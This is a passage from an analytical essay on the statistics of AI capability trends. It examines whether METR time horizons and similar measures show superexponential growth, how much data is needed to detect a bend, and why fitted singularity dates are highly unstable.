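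standard error ≈ 13.4σ/(√n · T²)

The number 13.4 is the square root of 180. The 180 appears because the part of x² that a straight line cannot fit has a variance of T⁴/180 when the dates are spread evenly.

A series of 14 models over three years with a σ of 0.6, meaning that a typical horizon is off by a factor of 1.5, gives a standard error of 0.24. That is larger than the effect of 0.21 that the analyst is trying to detect. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects acceleration when the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 0.39. If the 10% rule is true, about 22% of such series pass that threshold, a probability called the power of the test. The estimates that pass are also too high, because 0.39 is already almost twice the true value.

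Each row of the next table changes one feature of this example, except the second and third, which change more than one to keep the number of models per year roughly constant.

| Case | True c | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, 3 years, noise of 0.6, 2 doublings a year | 0.21 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9 models over 2 years | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9% |
| 21 models over 4.5 years | 0.21 | 0.09 | 78% |
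| Noise of 1 doubling | 0.21 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Each doubling 5% shorter instead of 10% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 2.8 doublings a year | 0.41 | 0.24 | 53% |

Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%, which here takes about 4.5 years of data. Without a longer window, they would need about 110 models instead of 14, or measurements with a typical error of 16% instead of 50%. Lengthening the window helps more than adding models because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square of the window's length, but only to the square root of the number of models. An observer who kept extending the same series would reach 80% power slightly sooner, after about four years, because growth under the 10% rule keeps getting faster.

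The last row matters for METR's data because the bend increases with the square of the growth rate, and METR's horizons have doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. At that pace, the test would detect the 10% rule about half the time. It would detect a sharp hyperbola, with a q of 1 or 2, in most series even at two doublings a year. Failing to find a bend is therefore fair evidence against the sharpest curves, but weak evidence against the gentler ones that forecasters use.

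Detecting a bend would still not reveal its cause. If the doubling time fell from 7.2 months to 5.1 in the middle of the three years and was constant before and after, a quadratic fit would give the same c of 0.21. The quadratic would typically differ from the broken trend by 2.5%, and telling them apart at the same level of noise would take more than 1,600 models. Steady exponential growth with a single jump would also give a c of about 0.21 if every model released in the last eight months of the window had a horizon 1.6 times as long as the old trend implied.

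### Errors that do not average out

The formula treats each model's error as a separate draw from the same distribution, but the newest models have the largest errors. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If every point were that noisy, even the faster-growing series in the table would show the 10% rule less than a third of the time.

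The newest model is also one of the two points that most influence the bend, because it is at the end of the window. In the 14-model example, doubling the last horizon raises the fitted c by about 0.19, nearly as much as the effect of the 10% rule.

Errors that models share can make the curves harder or easier to tell apart than independent errors would, depending on which models share them. An error common to all models moves the whole line up or down without changing its shape, which is why METR considers comparisons between models a bit more certain than the individual horizons. Errors common to a few neighbouring models make a bend harder to detect than independent errors do. Models released around the same time often come from the same companies, use similar training methods, and succeed or fail on the same tasks. If the 14 models came in tight groups of about three, with a correlation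 of 0.5 between the errors in each group, they would contain as much information about the bend as seven independent models, and the chance of detecting the 10% rule would fall from 22% to 15%. METR's published intervals don't help an analyst correct for this, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model.

The tasks are also related. Nguyen and Fithian count only 79 families among METR's 228 tasks and call the assumption that all attempts are independent "certainly wrong". Their statistical model allows tasks in a family to be unusually hard or easy together, and accounts for the fact that an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

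Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% without the publicly available tasks, which shows how much a few related tasks can matter. METR traced the model's gain over Claude Opus 4.5 on those tasks almost entirely to RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. The gain appears to be real. But if Opus 4.6 were the last of the 14 models in the example, removing the public tasks would lower the fitted c by 0.14, or two-thirds of the bend under the 10% rule.

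### Few long tasks have measured human times

A horizon can't be more accurate than the human task times used to calculate it. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have no valid timings to average. The error of a single expert estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings.

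These errors affect old and new models differently, so they can bend the series as well as shift it. When METR tried to correct for them, the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, while those of the newest models fell. Capping all tasks at eight hours also lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15% and older ones by less. When METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, about as much as it thinks they already contain, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150%.

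Easy tasks can distort the newest horizons too. METR's logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now had more successes. No other model's horizon changed substantially.

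The change of task suite in January 2026 also affected the recent end of the trend most. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by almost a fifth, while its estimate since 2019 barely changed. Comparing the two periods would therefore have shown more acceleration after the change, even with the same AI systems.

### Records and start dates

Analysts usually fit trends only to models that set a record when they came out. This makes sense for following the frontier, but it also selects for lucky measurements. If two equally capable models come out together and each measurement has an error of 0.6 doublings, the one that measures higher will on average appear 0.34 doublings better than it is. With five such models, the average exaggeration is 0.7 doublings.

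A constant exaggeration would not bias an estimate of curvature, but the exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, which has changed a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, included only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023 and far more after that. If the number of equally capable candidates rose from two to five late in the three-year window, selection alone could add about 0.12 to the fitted c. The same rise early in the window would bend the curve the other way, so the bias has no fixed direction.

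The formula for the standard error also assumes that the analyst chose the window before looking at the data. In this debate, analysts have mostly chosen start dates after seeing the data. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%, so a 2023 start date showed little acceleration. Later, after a run of steep results, 2024 became the start date that attracted the most attention. An analyst who runs five independent tests at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping windows aren't independent, so they raise the risk by less, but it is still higher than the stated 5%.

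Starting the series later also discards the information needed to measure a bend. In the table above, shortening the series from three years to two almost triples the standard error of c. Data since 2024 may give a reasonable estimate of the recent growth rate, but they contain very little evidence about whether that rate is still rising.

### What an ideal observer could detect

A theoretical result gives a rough idea of how soon anyone could recognise acceleration if capability were measured without error. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats progress as a sequence of separate improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying capability by the same factor. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate under steady growth, while under accelerating growth each one raises the logarithm of that rate by a fixed amount, ℓ.

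Their observer sees every improvement and the exact moment it arrives, and knows both the starting rate and the value of ℓ to test for. The observer waits for a number of improvements fixed in advance and then decides once. To keep the chance of error at or below a chosen level in both directions, the observer needs about

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error, which makes the first factor about 3.19. The approximation is best when ℓ is small. The power of two-thirds arises because the evidence accumulates slowly at first. After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has changed by kℓ, and each waiting time adds evidence in proportion to the square of that change. The total after n improvements therefore grows as ℓ²n³, and the observer can decide once it passes a fixed amount.

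Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a growth exponent r of 1.39, in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine improvements to decide, which take 17.3 months on average. The singularity is then 1.67 months away on average, with a 5% to 95% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. Smaller improvements allow an earlier decision because the randomness in their timing averages out over many steps. With improvements of 1%, the observer needs 130, which take 6.6 months, leaving about ten months before the singularity.

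The 10% rule accelerates more gently than this example. If each doubling is a single improvement, ℓ is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 14 doublings. METR's whole series covers just under 15, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its values unreliable. Treating each doubling as one random event is an extreme assumption, and a smoother process would be easier to recognise. But real observers have far less information than the ideal one. They see occasional model releases with noisy scores, and they must estimate the starting rate from the same data.

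Not knowing the starting rate would probably raise the required number of improvements by a factor of about 1.59, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. Not knowing ℓ is a deeper problem, because an acceleration can be so slight that its data look almost exactly like those of steady growth. No test based on a fixed number of improvements can guarantee to detect every acceleration, so the observer has to specify the smallest one worth finding. The result also does not cover someone who repeats the test after every new improvement, or growth that starts accelerating at an unknown date, though both cases are closer to how people follow AI progress.

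### Detectors tested on simulated data

Orban tested a detector for "jolting" growth on artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and jolting growth. The detector smooths each series, estimates its first three derivatives, and checks for a pronounced and sustained peak of the expected shape. At low noise, it detected 95% of the jolts and wrongly flagged 5% of the other series. At high noise, the figures were 85% and 15%.

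These rates are hard to apply to AI. An ordinary exponential also meets Orban's definition of a jolt, so the detector must be separating the simulated series by some other feature of their shapes. It might do worse on accelerations with a different shape, such as the gentle one in the 10% rule. Orban never ran the detector on real AI data, because he could not find series that were long and consistent enough. He concludes that the work supports the hypothesis of jolting progress, but his simulations only test the method.

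Ho and colleagues tried their detector on real data, after placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. Their test fits two straight lines that meet at a date estimated from the data, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, provided that all models sped up. Noise made the most difference. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

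The quick detection came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady growth, the test falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observations. Even if the test never missed a real doubling of the growth rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, raising a 50% probability to 72%. They call the test fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

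The simulations also had more models and smaller errors than METR's data. One example has 60 new models a year, with an error in each model's capability equal to about one month of progress. METR's enlarged series has about five models a year, and an error of 0.6 doublings is more than three months of progress at two doublings a year. A shortage of models therefore cannot explain the high rate of false alarms. Fitting the date of the break to the data probably explains some of it, since the fit can use whichever date makes the later slope look steepest.

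On the real scores, the test found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2, so the result did not count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Epoch AI's later analysis of its index found a break in the same month, but the two findings are not independent because both analyses draw on Epoch's collection of benchmark results.

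### A failure to find curvature is not proof of exponential growth

A ratio of 1.95, just below a threshold of 2, does not show that growth was steady, and neither does a non-significant result from a test for curvature in general. In the 14-model example, the test finds no significant curvature in 95% of series if growth is exponential and in 78% if it follows the 10% rule. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing a non-significant result should afterwards give the exponential a probability of only 55%.

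To show that growth is close to exponential, an analyst has to say how large a bend would matter and then rule out anything larger. If the 14 models gave an estimated c of exactly zero, the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.39 to 0.39. That range includes series in which each doubling takes about a sixth less time than the one before, and series in which each takes about a fifth more. If growth is exponential, an analyst needs 4.5 years of data for an 80% chance of ruling out the 10% rule, the same amount needed to detect the rule when it is true.

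Ho and colleagues ran into the general problem when they checked whether the errors in their scores were normally distributed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no departure from normality (p-value about 0.81), but three other tests rejected normality on the same data. If they had run only the first test, its result might have looked like confirmation that the errors were normal.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds nearly equal scores for four growth trends. We would expect this from a series too short to separate them, whichever is closest to the truth. The lack of proof for exponential growth also doesn't favour any particular rival. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and for that an S-curve only has to be compatible with the data. A forecast that growth will level off would need evidence against the curves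 that keep rising.

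## Does the answer depend on the unit in which capability is measured?

Longer and cleaner data series could show whether time horizons grow superexponentially, but not whether AI capability does, because capability has no agreed unit. The same progress can be linear in one unit, exponential in another and hyperbolic in a third. Human time has a clearer meaning than most of the alternatives, but doubling it doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty.

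### One series of improvements on three scales

The first version of a hypothetical AI bookkeeper makes five mistakes in every 60 hours of work. Each year's version makes one fewer, and customers pay twice as much per hour for it as they did for the previous version.

| Year | Mistakes eliminated | Price per hour | Hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | $2 | 15 |
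| 2 | 2 | $4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | $8 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | $16 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | $32 | infinite |

The number of eliminated mistakes rises linearly, and the price rises exponentially. After n years, the number of hours between mistakes is 60/(5 − n), a hyperbola with a singularity in year five. Replacing each price P with 60/(5 − log₂ P) turns the exponential into the hyperbola. The bookkeeper is still the same, and all three columns rank its versions in the same order. The infinity in the last row means only that no mistakes are left.

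Whether capability grows faster than exponentially depends on the unit in which it is measured, though some changes of unit don't affect the answer. Converting minutes to hours leaves every doubling time the same. Squaring an exponential halves its doubling time but leaves it exponential, and squaring a hyperbola doesn't change its singularity date. The shape of the curve changes when the new unit stretches some parts of a logarithmic plot more than others.

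### Benchmark scores, indices and human time

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to flatten eventually. Suppose a model's odds of success grow exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 a year, which is one unit on a natural-log scale. Its score could then go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years, an S-curve that speeds up and then slows down even though the odds grow at a constant rate. A score that levels off near the top of a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the model's progress is slowing.

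The choice of questions can also change the shape of the curve. The forum essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems, but all 60 may have depended on one skill it previously lacked. According to the essay, such scores can roughly rank models but don't measure how fast they improve, and METR's time horizons are a more natural unit because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test.

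The Epoch Capabilities Index has no ceiling, but the size of its units is set by convention. Epoch assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark of typical steepness, a rise from 27% to 50% then counts as one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that other curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would space the models differently. He expects this to change the details more than the overall picture.

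Lewis argues that Epoch's nearly straight line and METR's exponential are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The growth rates reported for the two series support this. Before 2024, METR's horizons doubled about 1.6 times a year and Epoch's index gained 8.3 points a year. Afterwards, the horizons doubled about 3.3 times a year and the index gained 15.5 points a year, so one doubling corresponds to about five points in both periods.

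Neither axis is obviously the right one. The time horizon rose from almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that step would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, but if it were proportional to the index, the step would be ordinary. Lewis also doubts that the two series independently confirm the 2024 speed-up, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, which could distort both series in the same way.

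Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by specifying the unit their forecast needs. AI 2027's time-horizon method estimates when the horizon will reach a certain length, so the shape of the horizon's growth matters regardless of how "true" capability is changing. But the horizon may grow superexponentially because of how task length relates to difficulty, even if the underlying ability isn't accelerating.

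### How human time converts into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time humans need to complete it, using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their main model is an item response model with a spline that converts human time into average difficulty. METR's regression assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The spline comes close to this over most of the range, but between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones.

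A system's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability. A small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian therefore conclude that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of task length adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty between two and 30 minutes and a full unit everywhere else. If the ability of successive AI systems rose by two units a year, their time horizon would go from three minutes to 30 in five months, then take 20 months to reach five hours. The doubling time would fall from six months to six weeks as the horizon passed two minutes, and return to six months at 30 minutes. An analyst whose data ended in the two-to-30-minute range would see acceleration,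 and one whose data began there would see a slowdown, even though ability grew at a constant rate throughout.

The leading models in METR's data crossed this range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, around the time of the apparent break in trend. But the flat stretch probably did not cause the break, because METR's regression smooths it out. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to minutes, and the results almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's plot may therefore track ability more closely than it tracks the task length that a system completes half the time.

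The speed-up since 2024 should then appear on the ability scale too, but a gentler bend is less certain to appear. If the horizons were spread evenly over 15 doublings, an R² of 0.996 would still allow them to differ from the fit by typically about 20%, roughly the size of the bend that AI 2027's 10% rule produces over three years.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates on families of tasks left out of the fit. On average, their two models scored better than a version of METR's regression on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, while the curves for the strongest systems were nearly the same. Their corrections therefore mainly affect the middle of the series, which matters as much as the ends when judging whether the trend bends. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

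They also warn that the relation may change again for tasks longer than METR's current ones. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply, and a steep one would make them stall. Lifland argues that doublings get easier at long horizons, which amounts to predicting that the conversion curve flattens. If each doubling added 10% less difficulty than the one before, as under the 10% rule, even a system whose ability rose at a constant rate would reach an infinite horizon on a finite date.

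The time a task takes humans is a poor unit of capability where it barely predicts whether models succeed. On a task suite without that problem, METR's β, which measures how steeply a model's success rate falls as human time increases, averages about 0.6. At that value, adding one unit to a model's log-odds of success on every task multiplies its time horizon by 3.2, while at a β of 0.25 the same improvement multiplies it by 16. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25, because horizons there would have little meaning.

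The result also depends on whose time the researchers use. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) measured the difficulty of 50 computational mathematics problems by the average time of the five fastest human solvers. On this scale, the best AI systems had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours in April 2026, and the longest horizons had doubled about every 75 days, compared with METR's 129 days for models since 2023. The faster growth could come from the subject, the timing method or the choice of models. An exponential trend would remain exponential after a switch from ordinary professionals' times to the fastest solvers' times if one were a fixed multiple or a fixed power of the other, but under other relationships it might not.

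### Does the required success rate matter?

METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for much practical work. To estimate horizons at higher rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

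p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks had proportionally more steps. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 cubed is close to a half. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves, which replace t/h with (t/h)^k. A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a k below 1 means failure becomes less likely per minute as a task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and METR's human participants had a k of about 0.37. The table compares three success curves for a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, using a k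 of 0.6 for the Weibull curve and a β of 0.6 for METR's.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 15 hours | 25 hours |

The three curves are constructed to agree at 50%, but their 99% horizons differ by up to a factor of 17. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, though Ord finds the Weibull more plausible a priori and regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Holmes and Schmitt tested the constant-rate model on their mathematics problems and found moderate support, with a median R² of 0.92 after grouping the problems by length.

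A falling curve across tasks also doesn't prove that the failure rate falls within a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the long tasks that a system completes will mostly be those with low rates, so the average rate will appear to decline with length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a mixture can exactly reproduce METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is with a β of 0.6.

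Repeated runs give more information about whether failure rates change within tasks. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task with the same failure rate. The curve for two successes should therefore lie exactly one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one. A declining failure rate would make the gap larger. Zhao found no clear case of a larger gap in METR's data. For the five leading models in the original suite, the gap was smaller, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task or that difficulty increases faster than human time. In the enlarged suite, most leading models showed the same pattern, but none did so clearly when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The conclusions also depend on assumptions about the tasks and runs that cannot be verified from the data.

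The choice of success rate affects the trend only if the success curve changes shape from one AI model to the next. If the shape stays the same, the 99% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate. Under Ord's original model and a doubling time of 129 days, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about seven months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon a little over two years after it. Any acceleration would appear at all three success rates.

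Measured growth can depend on the success rate used to define the time horizon. A reader of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated that the 50% horizon was about 5.2 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and 10.6 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Between these two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from two hours and 17 minutes to four hours and 49 minutes, but by those ratios the 80% horizon rose only from 26 to 27 minutes.

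### Measuring AI against human reliability

People also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human participants had a fitted success rate of 50% on 98-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks, and extrapolating their curve gives about 3% on one-month tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an AI model is more reliable than these participants. GPT-5's was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

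The post compares METR's logistic curves for people and AI. In log-odds, each curve is a straight line, a − b log₂ t, where a is the log-odds on a one-minute task and b is how much they fall with each doubling of length. The human-relative horizon is the length at which the two lines cross:

H = 2^[(a_AI − a_human)/(b_AI − b_human)]

As the slopes b_AI and b_human approach each other, the denominator goes to zero. If the slopes become equal and the AI model's line starts higher, the lines never cross, so the model is more reliable at every task length and H is infinite. METR's own horizon, 2^(a/b), becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would mean that task length no longer affects success.

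Modest changes in slope can therefore make the human-relative horizon, H, grow explosively. Suppose an AI model starts 1.55 units of log-odds above people, about the lead GPT-5 had. Slope gaps of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 then give horizons of 3.6 hours, 21 hours, 770 hours and 36 million hours, respectively. If the gap shrinks at a constant rate, the logarithm of H follows a hyperbola, so H grows faster than any hyperbola.

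The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Under the small-sample AIC, a hyperbola received 99% of the weight on the human-relative horizon, while the exponential scored slightly better on METR's. The hyperbola's large advantage is evidence that AI models were approaching the human slope, but not separate evidence that their ability was accelerating, because the formula produces superexponential growth even when the approach is steady.

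The hyperbola gave September 2026 as the date when AI would surpass METR's participants on tasks of every length. A straight line through the slopes themselves gave a date around 2029. The post prefers the earlier date because the slopes are very noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even among OpenAI's models alone.

Claude Opus 4.5 then reached a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The calculation divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope, which was close to zero because the slopes were 0.40 and 0.38. With all else equal, a model slope of 0.42 would have given a horizon of about 670,000 minutes, and a slope of 0.48 would have given about 210 minutes. The post cautions against taking the 444 billion figure literally.

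A shallow slope can also result from failures on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower than earlier models on the shortest tasks, and one reader suspected that poor results on tasks well below its horizon explained the extreme value. A model can therefore get a higher human-relative horizon by doing worse on short tasks, as long as it doesn't also do worse on long ones. METR's March 2026 correction has since changed the estimated slopes also.

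The human curve is no more reliable. METR considers its participants poorly motivated to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This change reduces Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 12 billion and reverses the ranking of the two models. The projected date for AI to surpass people moves only from September to December 2026.

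The human curve also pools people of different ability. Ord noted that this alone could make success appear to decline more slowly with task length, because the people who succeed on long tasks are disproportionately the strongest. An AI model's success rate could match the pooled slope and still fall faster with task length than any individual participant's.

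## Why do fitted singularity dates move so much?

Every hyperbola fitted to AI capability data implies a singularity date, which can shift by years when an analyst adds one AI model to the data or changes one assumption. The date depends on how quickly the growth rate is rising, which is hard to estimate from a short series. If the data are also consistent with a growth rate that isn't rising, the range of possible dates has no upper limit.

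### Two formulas for the time left

The relative growth rate of the hyperbola A(t) = C/(t_s − t)^q is the rate of change of ln A. Calling it G,

G = q/(t_s − t), so t_s − t = q/G

The time left until the singularity is the exponent divided by the current growth rate. A few years of data give a reasonable estimate of the growth rate. The exponent is harder to estimate, because it affects only the bend of the curve.

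A second formula does without the exponent. The growth rate rises at a rate of dG/dt = q/(t_s − t)², which equals G/(t_s − t). The time left is therefore also

t_s − t = G/(dG/dt)

or the growth rate divided by its own rate of change. With g for the growth rate in doublings per year and c for the size of the bend, as in the quadratic approximation used earlier, this is g/(2c).

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. In the earlier example of the 10% rule, it fell from 7.9 months to 4.1 over three years. If it keeps falling at that pace, it reaches zero a little over three years later. Fitting a hyperbola extends this line to zero, so a small error in the slope moves the singularity date a long way.

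### A denominator close to zero

The same series of 14 models over three years has a growth rate of two doublings a year and a bend of 0.21, with a standard error of 0.24 on the bend. The central estimate puts the singularity 2/(2 × 0.21), or about 4.75 years, after the middle of the window. If the bend is one standard error larger, the singularity comes 2.2 years after the middle of the window, less than nine months after the last model in the data. If the bend is one standard error smaller, it is slightly negative and there is no singularity. The growth rate contributes much less to the uncertainty. A change of one standard error, about 0.19 doublings a year, moves the date by about five months.

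Fieller's theorem, a standard method for finding a confidence region for the ratio of two uncertain quantities, keeps every value of the ratio not rejected by the data. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that this gives a finite interval only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero and the ratio arbitrarily large. The confidence region may then be two pieces that each run to infinity, or the whole number line, as *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes.

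In the example, Fieller's method gives a two-piece 90% confidence set that excludes only values between −5.4 and 1.6 years. A negative value means that growth is slowing, so no singularity lies ahead. The data therefore rule out a singularity within about six weeks of the last model, but they allow any later date or no singularity at all.

The usual textbook approximation would hide this by giving a symmetric interval around the central estimate, here from 4.2 years before the middle of the window to 13.7 years after it. That interval includes dates that have already passed and excludes a singularity 20 years away, which the data cannot reject. Franz reports that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. This includes the ordinary bootstrap, in which an analyst refits the curve to resampled data and reports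 the middle 90% of the dates. The result does not apply if the analyst can rule out a denominator near zero in advance, but forecasters who are still asking whether growth is exponential cannot do that.

Averaging the dates from many refits doesn't produce a stable estimate. Suppose four refits give bends of 0.45, 0.21, 0.01 and −0.03. The formula turns these into 2.2, 4.8, 100 and −33 years, which average 18 years. If the third bend were 0.001 instead of 0.01, a change of less than a twentieth of the standard error, the average would be 243 years. Franz notes that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, so more refits would not make the average settle. In the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are both centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios varies as much as a single ratio.

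Probabilities avoid this problem because each refit counts once, however distant its date. If the true bend is 0.21, about 19% of such series show no upward bend and so give no singularity date. About half give a date within 4.75 years of the middle of the window, and about two-thirds give one within ten years.

Analysts make the error worse if they publish a date only when the bend is statistically significant. In the example, the bend has to exceed 0.39 to be significant, which puts the singularity at most about 2.5 years after mid-window. Every significant result would therefore give a date about one year after the last model or sooner, even though the true date is more than three years after it. Franz warns of the same effect for ratios in general. If researchers report only ratios with finite confidence intervals, the true confidence level can be arbitrarily low.

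With enough data, the interval for the singularity date has both a lower and an upper limit, but it can still span more than a decade, even when the data can show that growth is accelerating. For example, 21 models over 4.5 years give a 78% chance of detecting the 10% rule, but a central estimate of 0.21 then gives a 90% interval from 2.8 to about 15 years after the middle of that period.

### Trading the exponent against the date

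The first formula shows that the assumed value of q usually determines the date. If the data determine the growth rate but not the bend, raising q moves the singularity later in proportion, with little effect on the fit. At two doublings a year, a q of 5 puts the singularity 3.6 years away, and a q of 10 puts it 7.2 years away. Over a three-year window, the two curves typically differ by only about 7% once their levels and slopes match.

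In August 2025, a LessWrong contributor fitted hyperbolas to METR's horizons, and the results show the ridge clearly. The hyperbolas appeared to fit better than the exponential because the errors were measured differently for the two, but the fitted singularity dates still show how the choice of q affects the date.

| Exponent q | Singularity date | Days later than the previous date | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
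|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 6, 2025 | – | 1 day |
| 2 | May 6, 2026 | 181 | 1 month |
| 3 | November 15, 2026 | 193 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | May 29, 2027 | 195 | 7 months |
| 5 | December 11, 2027 | 196 | 1 year |

The dates are almost evenly spaced, as the formula predicts, because each extra unit of q should add 1/G to the wait. The exponential fitted to the same METR horizons by the same method grew at a rate of 1.84 a year, so 1/G is 198 days. The singularity date is therefore approximately the end of March 2025 plus 198 days for each unit of q, which the analyst chooses.

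At the best-fitting q of 40, this rule would put the singularity in the late 2040s. The contributor preferred a q no higher than 3, partly by analogy with physical systems and partly because of a claim attributed to Nikola Jurkovic, co-author of the AI 2027 timelines forecast, that a system able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could do any cognitive task a human can. If so, the singularity should follow a one-month horizon within a few months. Jurkovic replied that he had not meant this. His claim was closer to saying that a naive extrapolation puts 80% horizons at a month or more by the end of the decade, but that he expected them to be much longer by then and artificial general intelligence to have arrived. The contributor's date of 2025 or 2026 therefore came more from the analogy and the misreading than from the horizon data.

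Changing the family of curves can move the date as much as changing q. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its four capability measures, including one with a singularity. For METR's data, that curve was y = a + b/(t₀ − t), where y is the logarithm of the horizon. The time left until its singularity is twice the growth rate divided by the growth rate's rate of change, so the same two doublings a year and the same bend of 0.21 put the singularity 9.5 years away instead of 4.75. A double exponential with the same growth rate and bend never reaches a singularity.

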